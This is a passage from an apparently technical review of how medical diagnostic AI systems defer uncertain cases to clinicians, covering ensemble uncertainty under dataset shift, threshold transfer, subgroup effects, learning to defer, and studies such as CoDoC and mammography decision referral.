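| Malignant images among biopsy recommendations | 95.1% | 62.4% | 76.6% |
| Malignant images with a "no biopsy" suggestion | 14 of 3,574 | 0 of 236 | 0 of 236 |

On a like-for-like basis, then, the new dataset doubled the share sent to radiologists.

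The system deferred most of these unfamiliar images, but its advice on the rest was poor. If the ensemble had diagnosed all 614 images at a cut-off of 0.5, it would have made 204 errors: 162 false alarms and 42 missed cancers. With the 80% setting, it gave advice on 227 images and was wrong about 83, all of them benign nodules for which it recommended a biopsy. Deferring the same number at random would have left about 75 errors. The policy missed no cancers, but it suggested "no biopsy" for only six images, so it had little opportunity to miss any.

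A sharp rise in deferrals is also a practical problem. A department that planned for radiologists to read 311 of every 1,000 scans would have 630 to read. It could hire more radiologists, let a backlog grow or loosen the threshold, which would release the least reliable diagnoses. If the department can handle the extra work, patients are roughly as safe as they were without the AI, except for those who still receive bad advice from it. Even then, the system has little value at this hospital until someone fixes it.

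A jump in deferrals can warn a hospital that its patients differ from the training data. With the 50% setting, only 20.5% of the TN3K images passed the first step, so about six of the first 30 would pass instead of the expected 15. If the true pass rate were 50%, six or fewer would pass less than once in 1,000 times. A hospital could notice this within a day, without waiting for confirmed diagnoses. If it deferred a fixed share of patients, deferrals would not rise, so it should also track how many patients pass the original threshold.

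Lundström and Lindvall note that monitoring a model's outputs misses shifts that harm its performance without changing the distribution of those outputs. For example, an ensemble that detects drains would raise no alarm in an emergency department full of untreated patients, because almost all its outputs would be confident and unanimous.

Differences in image preparation may also have caused part of the shift in TN3K. Sadib and colleagues cropped the original images using rectangles around each nodule, but cropped the TN3K images using detailed outlines. They could not separate the effect of cropping from the effects of different equipment and patients. They also did not test one network alone on TN3K, so their results do not show whether five networks handled the shift better than one.

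### Ensembles and single networks under shift

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) made the most direct medical comparison in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. They trained networks on 35,126 retinal photographs from the United States and tested them on 2,929 from India, which were noisier and taken with different equipment. They compared single networks with ensembles of three, deferring the photographs with the highest entropy. For the ensembles, they calculated entropy from the networks' average prediction, so the comparison tests averaging rather than disagreement between networks.

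At home, deferral worked well for both. Deferring half of the American test photographs removed 82% of a single network's errors and 86% of an ensemble's. On the Indian photographs, the published accuracies give the following errors per 1,000 patients:

| Share deferred | Single network | Same share deferred at random | Ensemble of three | Same share deferred at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | – | 125 | – |
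| 50% | 62 | 69 | 38 | 63 |
| 70% | 44 | 41 | 30 | 38 |

The single network's confidence was almost useless for choosing which patients in India to defer. The ensemble's average remained useful, although less so than for patients like those in the training data. This is the clearest evidence for an ensemble in any of these tests.

The ensemble was nevertheless wrong about some of the patients it was surest of. Its error rate was about 10% among the most confident 30% of patients, but only about 4% among the next 20%. An average can be very close to 0 or 1 only if all the members are, so the members must have shared these confident errors. Disagreement would not have caught them either. (Some may reflect differences in how experts in the two countries graded the photographs.)

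Among the 30% of Indian patients about whom the single network was most confident, its AUC fell from 0.922 to 0.554, and the ensemble's fell from 0.942 to 0.674. A hospital that looked only at AUC across all patients would have missed this drop, because the single network's overall AUC was higher in India than in the United States, where it was 0.874.

Band and colleagues also trained networks on photographs of eyes with no worse than moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 photographs of severe disease. Deferral worked much better on this shift than on the shift to new cameras and a new population. A network with dropout averaging made no errors on the retained photographs once it deferred about half, while a single ordinary network had to defer nearly 20 percentage points more to achieve this. The shift to severe disease may have been easier because severe retinopathy mostly shows stronger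 versions of signs that appear in the training photographs.

*Benchmarking Common Uncertainty Estimation Methods with Histopathological Images under Domain Shift* (Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues, 2023) studied breast cancer in lymph node tissue from five Dutch centres, which used three types of scanner. The researchers cut slides into small tiles and used maximum class probability to decide which tiles to defer. The table gives balanced accuracy on the retained tiles, averaged over all deferral rates, with the standard deviation over five repetitions.

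| Test tiles | Single network | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| New centres, familiar scanner | 0.938 ± 0.009 | 0.935 ± 0.004 |
| New centres, new scanners | 0.940 ± 0.015 | 0.964 ± 0.004 |

The ensemble helped with new scanners but not with new centres that used a familiar scanner. Its results also varied less between repetitions. However, dropout and test-time augmentation both reached 0.961 on the new scanners with one trained network, so most of the gain did not require an ensemble. All the tiles came from only 50 slides, so the evidence is weaker than the number of tiles might suggest. Mehrtens and colleagues also compared maximum class probability with entropy and variance among the predictions, and concluded that maximum class probability was well suited to the task.

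Other tests give less reason to expect any score to do better than the class probability in every setting. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets without any shift, and none consistently beat a simple class probability. Bungert and colleagues added shifts in four medical tasks. They did not include a deep ensemble, but the closest method they tested, dropout averaging, had the best results overall. On chest x-rays, it gave an AURC of 0.149 on familiar data and 0.221 on data from a collection left out of training, compared with 0.153 and 0.231 for the plain class probability. The shift worsened the AURC by more than 0.07 with either score, while dropout averaging improved it by 0.01 at most.

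One of the largest rises in AURC in that study, from 0.005 to 0.493, was for skin lesions of types missing from the training data. The higher value is about what a coin toss between benign and malignant would give. Dropout averaging gave the same AURC as the plain class probability in every skin test, so it probably had no effect on those networks. On chest x-rays, dropout averaging improved deferral when the images were too bright and worsened it when they were too dark, so a hospital can't assume that a method that works under one shift will work under another.

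Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that a network's class probability barely responds to some changes in its internal features. Their score uses this neglected part of the features to measure how typical an image is of its predicted class. Across five network designs, it matched or improved on the class probability in 382 of 385 tests under shift, with the largest gains where the class probability was weakest. However, the tests used everyday photographs, and the score might miss an untreated pneumothorax, since an x-ray with no drain could look entirely typical of the healthy class.

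### Moving a threshold to another hospital

A threshold chosen to defer 20% of the development patients depends on those patients as well as on the model. At another hospital, a noisier scanner may raise the model's uncertainty for every patient, and the same threshold could then defer more than 20% of them.

The mix of patients can also change the deferral rate, even if the model treats each kind of patient as before. Suppose it defers 10% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones. It then defers 20% of all cases at a hospital where 20% are borderline, and 35% at a referral centre where half are borderline.

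Thresholds are unstable even when the patients resemble the training data. Sadib and colleagues set thresholds on 400 images in each of five internal rounds, and the share of images sent to radiologists ranged from 22.9% to 39.3%. The probability below which the policy could suggest "no biopsy" ranged from 0.01 to 0.38. On TN3K, loosening the first step from the 80% to the 90% setting *raised* the share sent to radiologists from 63.0% to 74.3%, because each setting had its own probability thresholds for the second step.

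The scores of recent local patients, without their diagnoses, are enough to set a new threshold that restores the 20% deferral rate. Correcting the probabilities requires confirmed local diagnoses, and how much the correction helps depends on what has changed.

The fall in correct biopsy recommendations on TN3K illustrates this. Internally, the 80% policy recommended a biopsy for 79.8% of malignant images and 10.4% of benign ones. Malignant images made up 71.5% of the original dataset but only 38.4% of TN3K. If nothing else had changed, the share of biopsy recommendations that were for malignant nodules would have been

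$$\frac{0.384\times0.798}{0.384\times0.798+0.616\times0.104}\approx 0.83.$$

The actual figure was 62%. The disease's lower prevalence therefore explains the drop from 95% to about 83%, which a prevalence correction could address. The further drop to 62% came from the model's poorer performance on the new images. It recommended a biopsy for 22% of the benign images, more than twice the internal rate, and for only 58% of the malignant ones.

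Recalibration that keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk cannot undo that loss, and would leave AUC at 0.787. A hospital could get more accurate probabilities and a manageable number of deferrals, and still have a system that misclassifies many benign and malignant nodules. Sadib and colleagues did not recalibrate on TN3K, so how much it would help there is unknown.

Recalibration also cannot fix a false cue that all the members share. In the drain example, the members give the same outputs for a healthy patient and a patient with an untreated pneumothorax. If 5% of undrained patients at a new hospital have a pneumothorax, recalibration can raise the predicted probability for all of them from 1% to 5%, but no formula applied to identical outputs can separate the sick patients from the healthy ones. The developer has to retrain the networks with more untreated cases or give the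 system information it does not already use.

Checking the new thresholds can require many patients. Sadib and colleagues wanted at least 98% of "no biopsy" suggestions to be correct. All six suggestions on TN3K were correct, but at 95% confidence the true error rate could still be almost 40%. Supporting the 98% target would require 149 suggestions with no missed cancers, or about 15,000 images at the TN3K rate of six suggestions per 614 images.

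### Unequal effects on patient groups

A deferral threshold can work well on average but badly for a particular group of patients. Jones and colleagues examined this in five datasets, including one with 156,848 chest x-rays labelled for pleural effusion and for devices such as drains. They used the class probability to decide which cases to defer and found similar results with dropout, but did not test deep ensembles.

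Jones and colleagues analyze the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. Deferral removes the patients whose margins are closest to zero. For symmetric margin distributions, they prove that accuracy before deferral and the shape of the distribution together determine whether accuracy among the remaining patients steadily rises or falls as more are deferred.

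The table applies this to three invented groups. Each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the hospital defers every patient whose confidence is below 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy before deferral | Share deferred | Accuracy on retained patients | Model errors per 100 patients, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 48% | 96% | 16, then 2 |
| 0.2 | 58% | 67% | 65% | 42, then 12 |
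| −0.2 | 42% | 67% | 35% | 58, then 21 |

The gap in accuracy between the first two groups grows from 26 to 31 percentage points. In the third group, the model is wrong more often than right, and its accuracy falls as its confidence rises.

Jones and colleagues saw all these patterns in real data. On a sentence-pair task, deferring half the examples raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in one group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group. Accuracy in the worst-served group fell on photographs of faces, and on the effusion x-rays it rose at some deferral rates and fell at others. They also compared each system with a reference that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them over the groups at random. The worst-served groups did substantially worse under the real systems.

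As in the glaucoma test, deferral can lower accuracy among retained patients without harming a group. All three invented groups end up with fewer unchecked errors, but deferral removes 86% of the errors in the first group and only 63% in the third. An overall deferral rate or AURC would not show this difference, so a hospital should count unchecked errors separately for each group it has reason to worry about.

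Deferring more cases is an inefficient remedy if the model is confidently wrong about a group. Jones and colleagues had more success with a training method that uses group labels to make accuracy similar across groups before any deferral. With networks trained this way, deferral improved accuracy in every group. This method requires the developer to know the relevant groups in advance and label them in the training data. For untreated pneumothorax, that means recording which x-rays show a drain.

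## Whether clinicians do better on the deferred patients

Deferral prevents an error when the model would have been wrong and the clinician is right, and causes one when the model would have been right and the clinician is wrong. Write $e_M(x)$ for the chance that the model misdiagnoses a patient with data *x*, $e_C(x)$ for the chance that the clinician does, and *t* for the cost of the clinician's time, measured in errors. The hospital should defer the patient when

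$$e_M(x)-e_C(x)>t.$$

Chow's rule is the special case in which clinicians are equally accurate on every patient, which makes $e_C+t$ a constant, *c*. A model's class probability or an ensemble's disagreement can help estimate the model's error, $e_M$, but neither measures the clinicians' error, $e_C$.

### Two patients with the same model error

Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being wrong about each of two patients. The first has a blurred image, which the clinician would also misread 40% of the time. The second has a condition that was rare in the training data but that an experienced clinician recognises, misdiagnosing it only 5% of the time. The table adds a third patient, whose film the model treats as ordinary.

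| | Model's error | Clinician's error | Errors avoided per 100 such deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Rare but recognisable condition | 40% | 5% | 35 |
| Ordinary film | 10% | 1% | 9 |

A hospital that ranks patients by the model's error cannot separate the blurred image from the rare condition. It also defers the blurred image before the ordinary film, although of those two only the ordinary film benefits from a clinician. Ranking by the model's error would be enough if the clinician's error were always a fixed fraction of the model's, such as half, because the patients with the highest model error would then gain the most from deferral.

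The ensembles tested so far are poor at distinguishing uncertainty caused by ambiguous input from uncertainty caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. A system that could distinguish them would send the clinician cases of rare conditions but not blurred images, for which it might request a new image instead.

Even a perfect separation would not tell us the clinician's error rate. A clinician can sometimes resolve an image that is ambiguous to a model that sees only that image, by examining the patient, looking at an older scan or repeating a blurred one. But clinicians can also have the same gaps in knowledge as the model. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanoma without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty.

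### If clinicians make mistakes

Liu and colleagues' "F1 Overall" score assumes that clinicians are always right. Dropping that assumption changes the comparison between LDU and LD, the method without ensemble information. The table uses the deferral rates and errors calculated earlier from the published accuracies, and adds the clinicians' errors at three error rates.

| Errors per 1,000 patients | Clinicians never wrong | Wrong on 10% | Wrong on 20% |
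|---|---|---|---|
| Infarction: LD | 72 | 127 | 182 |
| Infarction: LDU | 62 | 100 | 138 |
| Comorbidity: LD | 87 | 141 | 195 |
| Comorbidity: LDU | 102 | 151 | 200 |
| Pleural effusion: LD | 12 | 81 | 150 |
| Pleural effusion: LDU | 26 | 62 | 98 |
| Pneumothorax: LD | 60 | 135 | 210 |
| Pneumothorax: LDU | 83 | 134 | 185 |

With perfect clinicians, LD leaves fewer errors than LDU on three of the four tasks because it defers more patients. LDU leaves fewer errors once clinicians' error rate on deferred patients exceeds 4% for pleural effusion, about 10% for pneumothorax, and about 30% for comorbidities. This calculation assumes that clinicians do equally well on both methods' deferred patients. LD's larger deferred group may include more easy cases, which would make LDU's advantage smaller than the table suggests.

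Estimating the number of errors after deferral requires the clinicians' error rate on the deferred patients, which may be higher than their average over all patients because the deferred patients may be hard for clinicians too. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients are hard. The model misdiagnoses 30% of the hard patients and 2% of the others, while clinicians misdiagnose 25% and 1%. Without deferral, the model makes 76 errors. A hospital that knows only its clinicians' overall error rate of 5.8% would expect 28 errors after deferring the hard patients, but there would be 66.

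### Training on experts' decisions

If the training data include a clinician's diagnosis for each patient, a deferral rule can learn where clinicians do better. Madras and colleagues call this learning to defer. Their loss counts the model's loss for each patient the model diagnoses and the clinician's loss for each patient it defers:

$$L=\sum_i\left[(1-s_i)\,\ell_i^{\text{model}}+s_i\,\ell_i^{\text{clinician}}\right],$$

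where $s_i$ is 1 if the system defers patient *i* and 0 if not. They prove that if the clinician's loss is the same for every patient, this reduces to the older method with a constant penalty for deferral, as in Liu and colleagues' study.

Madras and colleagues tested the idea on two datasets, one of criminal records and the other the Heritage Health data that Liu and colleagues later used for their comorbidity task. They had no decisions from real experts, so they trained a second network to act as the expert and gave it information that the model lacked. On the health data, this extra information was the patient's main group of conditions. The simulated expert was wrong 16% of the time, while the model was wrong 21% of the time.

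They then made the expert unreliable for men by flipping its prediction for 30% of them. If its original error rate was 16% for both sexes, it rose to about 36% for men. On average, deferring a woman would reduce the chance of an error from 21% to 16%, and deferring a man would raise it from 21% to 36%. On both datasets, learning to defer sent the expert more cases from the group for which the expert was reliable, and fewer from the other group, than the constant-penalty method did. It was also more accurate on the criminal records at every deferral rate. Real clinicians' weaknesses are unlikely to follow one recorded characteristic so closely, so this result shows that the method can work, but not how much it would help a hospital.

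Madras and colleagues did not test their simplest method, a pair of thresholds on the model's output, with the unreliable expert. Such thresholds must treat a man and a woman with the same output alike. LDU has a similar limitation. Liu and colleagues suggest that labels from several experts would let LDU defer only patients about whom humans are less uncertain than the model. But LDU's second stage receives only the ensemble's outputs, so if the blurred image and the rare condition produced the same 50 probabilities, it would have to treat them alike however many expert labels it trained on. To distinguish them, it would also need the patient's own data or a separate estimate of the clinician's error as input.

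### Doctors' grades for retinal photographs

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) used real doctors' decisions on retinal photographs, which several doctors had graded independently for diabetic retinopathy. For each photograph in the test set, a group of doctors had also discussed the case and settled on a final grade, which was treated as the truth. The doctors' error on a photograph was the share of individual doctors who disagreed with the final grade about whether the patient needed a specialist.

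Doctors were more likely than the model to be right on only about 5% of the photographs. Even so, dividing the photographs between them gave the lowest error rate, about 3.5%, compared with about 4% when the model graded everything and about 5.5% when doctors did.

Part of that improvement comes from second opinions. Raghu and colleagues kept the total number of doctors' readings fixed and divided the readings among the deferred photographs. With 1,000 readings for 1,000 photographs, automating 60% of the photographs leaves an average of 2.5 readings for each deferred one. If three doctors are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the doctors tend to make the same mistakes, as when a blurred image misleads them all, and there is no benefit if their mistakes always coincide.

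Raghu and colleagues compared two signals for choosing which photographs to send to doctors. One was $m(1-m)$, where *m* is a single network's estimated probability that the patient needs a specialist. It ranks patients in the same order as the maximum class probability. The other came from two additional networks, one trained to predict the model's errors and one to predict the doctors' errors. Patients went to doctors if the model's predicted error was high compared with the doctors'.

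Deferring patients based on the single network's output worked better than either full automation or doctors alone. Using the predicted difference between the model's and the doctors' errors worked better still, and it identified a larger share of photographs on which the model made no errors (44% compared with 35%). However, this prediction combined a new estimate of the model's errors with an estimate of the doctors' errors, and Raghu and colleagues did not test the two separately. Predicting the doctors' errors may therefore have contributed little to the improvement.

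The network that predicted doctors' errors was also trained on a substitute, which was whether the doctors disagreed with each other. A photograph that misled all of them in the same way would therefore count as easy, just as an ensemble misses an error that all its members share. Raghu and colleagues got much better results when they ranked the photographs by the actual difference between the doctors' and the model's errors than when they used either practical signal. No hospital could use that ranking, because it requires the true diagnoses, but the result suggests that better predictions of error would be worthwhile.

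### CoDoC

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) tested deferral on two diseases, in three countries and with seven diagnostic AIs. Their system, CoDoC, adds a deferral rule to an existing diagnostic AI without changing it. For each past patient, it needs only the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate how accurate the AI and the clinicians are at each score, smoothing over neighbouring scores because the data are often sparse. It then defers patients whose scores fall where clinicians do better. The developer chooses how to weigh sensitivity against specificity.

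Suppose the AI was wrong on 12 of 100 past patients with scores around 0.4 and 12 of 100 with scores around 0.6, while clinicians were wrong on 5 in the first group and 15 in the second. CoDoC would defer only the first group, because clinicians did better than the AI there. A threshold on the AI's uncertainty could not do this, because the AI is equally unreliable for both groups. However, CoDoC treats patients with the same score alike, so it could not separate the blurred image from the rare condition if their scores matched.

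The signal is the diagnostic AI's own output. Dvijotham and colleagues describe it in their code as the average score from an ensemble of diagnostic models. For the five commercial tuberculosis products they tested, it was the score each product reports. They did not use disagreement between models.

The British test set covered 25,856 women screened for breast cancer, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. The table compares this double reading with the AI alone and with two settings of CoDoC that defer to double reading.

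| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

When set for specificity, CoDoC would find about one more cancer and raise about 79 fewer false alarms per 10,000 women than double reading. It would also reduce readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. This is a clear improvement, though the figures imply that false alarms would fall by about 20%, less than the 25% given in the abstract.

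The setting that favours sensitivity is harder to judge. It would find about five more cancers per 10,000 women but raise about 98 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues describe its specificity as "non-inferior" to double reading, but their test allowed a loss of up to five percentage points. In a screening programme, a five-point loss would mean almost 500 extra false alarms per 10,000 women.

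CoDoC also improved on a second diagnostic AI, from a different developer, in an American dataset. It matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and needed 53% fewer readings. The test set had only about 30 cancers, so CoDoC and the radiologists probably each found 29.

### A case where deferral cannot help

The tuberculosis results show that deferral sometimes brings no benefit. Dvijotham and colleagues used chest x-rays from 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka. Everyone had a laboratory test for tuberculosis regardless of their x-ray, so finding the disease did not depend on the radiologists' opinions.

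For three of the five products, deferring some x-rays to a radiologist raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points with little change in sensitivity. For the product whose specificity rose least, radiologists had to read 270 x-rays per 1,000 people to avoid at most 17 false alarms, or about 16 readings per false alarm avoided. For the product whose specificity rose most, they had to read 263 to avoid up to 50, or about five readings per false alarm avoided.

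The other two products were so much better than the radiologists that deferral did not help. To check whether a better rule could have succeeded, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC defer patients in up to ten ranges of scores and trained it directly on the test patients. Even with this unfair advantage, CoDoC barely improved on the AI alone. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before installing a deferral system.

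The check applies only to rules that use the AI's score. Within a range of scores, radiologists might still do better than the AI on some patients, and another signal might identify those patients. Disagreement between models could be such a signal, but a researcher would have to show that it predicts where radiologists do better, rather than only where the AI is wrong.

### Decision referral in German mammography

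*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) uses two thresholds on an AI's cancer score. The AI labels mammograms with very low scores as normal without a radiologist. Very high scores trigger a warning, called a safety net, if the radiologist has not already marked the mammogram as suspicious. The radiologist decides on everything in between. Radiologists' past decisions helped set the thresholds, but the rule does not predict which individual mammograms a radiologist would get wrong, and it does not use disagreement between models.

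The main test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal mammograms from two screening sites that had supplied no training data, weighted to match an ordinary screening population. The AI alone was worse than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. The AI and radiologist together did better than the radiologist alone, by 2.6 percentage points in sensitivity and 1.0 in specificity, and the AI cleared 63.0% of the mammograms. An AI that is less accurate than radiologists overall can still be useful if it is more accurate on the cases it doesn't defer.

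Two features of the design probably make the combination look better than it is. Screening had detected all the cancers in the data, so none were missed by both radiologists or appeared between screening rounds. The study cannot show how many cancers of those kinds the AI would have cleared. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every safety-net warning. Some would reject correct warnings, which would lower sensitivity, or false ones, which would raise specificity.

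### Combining model and human uncertainty

In *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making*, Popat and Ive (2023) come closest to combining an ensemble's uncertainty with an estimate of the clinician's. They used 813 discharge summaries that several teams had labelled for depression. Their methods included deep ensembles and dropout averaging, and their measures of uncertainty included mutual information. They trained a model to predict disagreement among the human annotators and combined its predictions with the diagnostic model's uncertainty to choose which summaries to refer.

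Popat and Ive report that the combination improved triage. The evidence is limited because the annotators disagreed on only about 10% of the summaries, or roughly 80. Human disagreement is also an imperfect measure, as in the retinal study, because annotators can agree and be wrong.

The table lists the signals and the ways in which these studies used clinicians' decisions.

| Study | Signal about the model | Use of clinicians' decisions |
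|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | One network's output, or a prediction of its errors | To predict where doctors disagree |
| Dvijotham and colleagues | The AI's score, averaged for an ensemble | To find the scores at which clinicians do better |
| Leibig and colleagues | The AI's score | To choose two thresholds |
| Popat and Ive | Several measures, including ensemble disagreement | To predict where annotators disagree |

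The two large screening studies therefore support using a model's score or average score, together with clinicians' records, to decide which patients to defer. They did not test whether disagreement among an ensemble's models would have been a better way to choose patients for the clinicians.

### How clinicians react to a deferral

Leibig et al. and Dvijotham et al. used past decisions that radiologists had made without the AI. A radiologist who receives only deferred patients may behave differently. The hospital could send the clinician the patient without comment, say that the model deferred, or also show the model's tentative diagnosis, and each choice could affect the clinician's error rate.

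Showing the tentative diagnosis is risky because deferred patients are the ones on whom the model is least reliable. In the example of the rare condition, the clinician alone is wrong 5% of the time and the model 40%. If the clinician simply adopts the model's answer for a quarter of such patients, the error rate rises to

$$0.75\times0.05+0.25\times0.40\approx 0.14.$$

Deferral then avoids 26 errors per 100 patients instead of 35.

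Studies of AI advice give reason to expect such problems. *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, describes clinicians' reliance on AI second opinions as often miscalibrated, with some relying on them too much and others too little. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, warns that AI results can bias radiologists without their noticing, and that senior radiologists may put their own judgment first. But deferral differs from advice, because a clinician who hears only that the model deferred learns that the case may be hard and gets no diagnosis to copy. That message could prompt a closer look or unnecessary tests.

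Leibig and colleagues' design avoids the problem of copying by sending uncertain mammograms to the radiologist without the AI's classification. Deferral still changes the mix of cases the radiologist reads. If 6 of 1,000 women have cancer and the AI correctly clears 630 healthy ones, the radiologist reads the remaining 370 mammograms, among which cancer is 2.7 times as common as in the full group. Radiologists who notice this may recall more women, and they may tire faster without the easy cases.

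Past decisions cannot show how large these effects are. A hospital could measure them by randomly assigning deferred patients to the three kinds of message and comparing clinicians' errors and the time they take. Dvijotham and colleagues also call for prospective studies of how clinicians and the AI interact.

### Limits on clinicians' time

A hospital may not have enough clinicians to see every patient who would benefit. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a shortage of radiologists in screening programmes and predicts that the workload will grow as guidelines extend screening to younger and older women. The liver study reports that its system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. It found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI was better at diagnosing early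 scarring, so radiologists can use the remaining assessments for the cases they diagnose better.

If every case takes the same time, the hospital should rank patients by $e_M-e_C$ and defer from the top until the clinicians' time runs out. If cases take different amounts of time, it should rank them by errors avoided per minute. Suppose a clinician needs ten minutes for a patient with the rare condition and one minute for an ordinary film. Seeing one patient with the rare condition avoids 0.35 errors on average, while reading ten ordinary films in the same time avoids 0.90, even though the model is far more confident about those films.

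The cut-off should also change with the workload. When clinicians have spare time, the hospital can defer patients who would benefit only slightly, but on a busy day the same deferrals may displace patients who need a clinician more. CoDoC allows for this with an adjustable penalty on the deferral rate, whereas a fixed threshold on a model's confidence or an ensemble's disagreement stays the same regardless of workload.

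Clinicians may also become less accurate as their workload grows. Suppose they are wrong about 5% of patients when they see 200 a day and 8% when they see 300, and the model is wrong about 12% of the additional 100. Deferring those 100 patients prevents 12 model errors a day but raises the clinicians' errors from 10 to 24. The total rises by two errors a day, even though the clinicians are still more accurate than the model on those 100 patients.
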